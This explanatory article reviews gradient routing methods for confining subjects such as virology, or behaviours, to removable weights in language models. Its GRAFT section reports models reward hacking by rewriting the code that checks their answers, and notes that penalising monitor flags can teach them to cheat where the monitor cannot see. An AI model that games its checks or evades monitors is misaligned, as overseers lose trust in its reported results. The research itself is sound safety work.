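Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If the GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000, its ratio on virology is 0.6, a compute penalty of 40%. The step number comes from a curve of the form A(s + s₀)^−α, fitted to the ordinary model's loss at step s and solved for the s at which it equals the GRAM model's loss. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 on everything the developer keeps and 0 on everything removed.

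They first tested a model with 26 million weights on children's stories, reserving modules for four subjects, including alien encounters. These are the average ratios:

| Method | General stories | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The ratio is 0.78 even for models that never saw a story from the removed categories. Predicting a story about aliens mostly takes ordinary vocabulary, grammar and storytelling, which a model learns from other stories. No method could bring the ratio near 0 without destroying those abilities too. So the filtered models' score is a better lower limit than 0, and GRAM reaches it.

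Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, giving it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to matching filtering. Filtering took five times as much computation, because it needed a separate model for each of the five combinations of subjects they tested.

With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and trains a small add-on for each restricted subject. But these add-ons interfered with each other when several ran together, whereas GRAM's virology performance held up with all four modules on. GRAM also worked much better when labels were missing. With half of the data unlabelled, its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. However, its ratio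 on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training text in proportion. With both filtering and GRAM, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. They suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning general language, whereas a large one also learns a good deal of virology, which the filtered model can't learn from the rest of its training text.

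The trend is encouraging, though the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion weights, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep. They attribute this to changing how that run combined gradients without adjusting another setting to match.

They used the children's stories to test larger numbers of modules, from 4 to 20. Across that range, the ratio stayed at around 0.88 on general stories and around 0.9 on kept subjects. On removed subjects, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 before retraining and from 0.71 to 0.84 afterward, rising modestly as modules were added. They had fixed the total amount of text on restricted subjects, so each module had less to learn from as the number of modules grew.

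The larger drawback is the number of weights. Twenty modules of about 1.6 million weights each total about 32 million, more than the ordinary model's 26 million. Inactive modules don't slow the model down, but the modules' total size grows in proportion to the number of subjects, which Dar says is necessary for perfect separation.

### The price of isolation

GRAM has a setting that shows directly how isolation competes with shared learning. It is the probability that text on a restricted subject also updates the core. These are the ratios at the two extremes:

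| Probability | General stories | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

All four numbers rise together. At a probability of 1, the model does better on the kept subjects than an ordinary model does, but a little retraining restores the removed subjects almost completely. A story about aliens teaches storytelling as well as facts about aliens. If the core never learns from the story, it misses what the story teaches about storytelling, but if it always does, it also stores some knowledge of aliens. Roland and colleagues recommend a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 as a compromise.

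A second setting controls how often a random module runs during training on general text. If no module ever runs, the core scores 0.98 alone but only 0.87 with a module on, because the module interferes. If one always runs, the core comes to depend on having a module and scores 0.79 without one. At an intermediate frequency, the core scores about 0.93 with or without a module.

Some of the conflict comes from the behaviours themselves, and no setting can remove that part. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could improve the trade-off.

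### Routing cheating into disposable weights

Ward, Hu and colleagues applied routing to a tendency rather than a subject in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If the scoring has a loophole, training strengthens cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. A monitor can flag some of the cheating, but if developers subtract points for every flag, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

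GRAFT adds two equal sets of neurons, one of them disposable, to each feed-forward layer of a finished model and freezes the original weights. When the monitor flags an attempt, training on it updates only the disposable set, at double strength. Other attempts update both sets. Flagged attempts keep their score, so the model gains no advantage by avoiding the monitor. After training, the developers delete the disposable set.

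In the main experiment, a model with eight billion weights had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its answer and the code that checked the answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the check. The monitor detected this cheating only when the model replaced the check with one that always passes.

| Model | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
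| Points subtracted for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two sets of neurons without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |

GRAFT's final model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when cheating was impossible. In a control version without routing, deleting the same number of neurons in the same places left far more cheating, so GRAFT's low cheating rate depends on routing.

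It is less clear that the disposable neurons absorbed the kinds of cheating the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues point out that the model learned the flagged kind first and training then gave it little incentive to try others, so there may have been nothing to absorb. They call their evidence for absorption weak. In some exploratory tests, the updates didn't separate clearly between the two sets, whereas they had in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model.

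In their second experiment, Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on fixed examples of programming tasks, so the model's own exploration can't explain the results. Half of the examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. After deletion, the GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and a model trained only on honest examples each cheated about 30% of the time.

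This goes further than leaving the cheating out of training. But GRAFT never changes the original weights, and with those weights alone, the model cheated on 30% of the tasks. The neurons that remain must therefore be counteracting an ability that is still in the model. The experiment also used only one training run per method.

Routing can also discard useful learning. Honest attempts update both sets of neurons, so some of the skill learned from them may end up in the disposable set and be lost when that set is removed. In several of the smaller experiments, the GRAFT model did worse at the intended task than a model trained with penalties.

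### Masks for behaviours that nobody named

All of these methods require someone to list the behaviours before training. Dar criticises gradient routing for this and instead proposes semantic dropout masks, which are meant to let developers locate any behaviour after training. He calls the idea somewhat vague and theoretical, and his essay reports no test of it.

He first trains one set of weights on simple text to learn basic language, then freezes them. He then trains a second set, all starting at zero, on the full training data. For each input, a mask allows only a small share of the second set to run and be updated. Similar inputs get similar masks, so related material should end up in the same weights without anyone defining the subjects.

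To produce the masks, an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar meanings. The method multiplies this list by a random matrix and switches a neuron on if the result is positive. With two numbers per input and a matrix with rows (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0.5, −2), it might work like this:

| Input | Encoding | After the matrix | Neurons switched on |
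|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8, 1, −0.8, 0.25 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Who wrote *Macbeth*? | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5, 1.1, −0.5, −0.2 | 1, 2 |
| Sort these numbers | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.4, 0.2, 1.4, −1.9 | 2, 3 |

The two questions about Shakespeare share two neurons, and each question shares one neuron with the sorting task. A developer can later locate a behaviour by averaging masks and applying a threshold, as in the four-weight model.

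This version switches on about half of the neurons, while Dar wants a far smaller share, p. If the masks of two unrelated inputs are independent, the chance that both use a given weight is p². With p at 1 in 10,000, that is 1 in 100 million. In a model with a billion such weights, each input would use about 100,000, and two unrelated inputs would share about 10. Deleting every weight that one input uses would remove only 0.01% of the weights that the other uses.

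But the overlaps add up. If the model learned ten million unrelated behaviours, each weight would serve about 1,000 of them, so almost no weight would belong to only one behaviour. A developer who deleted 1,000 behaviours would remove nearly 10% of the weights that each remaining behaviour uses. With the masks, deleting one behaviour would have only a tiny effect on each of the others, which may be all a developer needs, but the counting argument would still apply.

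Dar's more serious objection is that information can leak between behaviours that often occur together. If many documents mention both a politician and a scandal, the weights for both are active at once, and each set can store information about the other subject. Deleting the scandal's weights might then leave some information about the scandal in the politician's weights. He thinks the problem is worse for gradient routing, because all of its weights run on every input and the mask controls only which ones are updated.

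His other objection is that isolation could weaken generalization. Keeping unrelated weights inactive reduces leakage, but it also encourages the model to separate related tasks more strictly, so it might learn Spanish without benefiting from what it knows of Italian. He suggests a second, wider mask for weights that run but don't learn, so that a specific behaviour could use a general one without storing its own details there. GRAM's results suggest the concern is justified, since its kept subjects did worst when the core learned nothing from them.

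The closest tested method is *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which tries to confine memorized text to reserved neurons. Each training sequence activates its own selection of these neurons and has to activate the same ones every time it is repeated. The method worked at several model sizes on children's stories. It isolated the memorized text less well when the selections were highly inconsistent between repetitions.

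Semantic masks could have more trouble with consistency. An encoder will always give the same passage the same mask, but a fact appears in many different passages. If the encoder embeds a biography of Marie Curie far from a chemistry exercise about polonium, the fact that she discovered the element could be stored in two sets of weights. Averaging the masks of biographies would find only one of them.

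### Reserved for a subject, or responsible for it?

Of these methods, GRAM comes closest to satisfying "only". With every module off, its general performance is nearly that of an ordinary model, because the core has learned to work without the modules. It satisfies "all" only if we don't count the grammar and vocabulary that virology papers share with other text. The modules contain most of the rest, which the model couldn't learn from the general text.

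But this method sets weights aside for each behaviour, which is practical only for a small number of behaviours. In the 800-million-weight model, each module is a tenth as wide as the core's feed-forward layers, so modules for four subjects add 40% to the size of those layers. Modules for a hundred subjects would add ten times the layers' original size. If developers discover after training that the model flatters its users, they have no module to switch off. Flattery would be somewhere in the core, along with every other behaviour that nobody named, and they would have to search for it as in any other model.

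Training can localize a subject only as finely as the data is labelled. The virology module learned from papers on every aspect of viruses, and nothing in the training separates one part of that knowledge from another. Switching the module off to prevent someone from making a virus more dangerous also removes the information it holds about stopping one.
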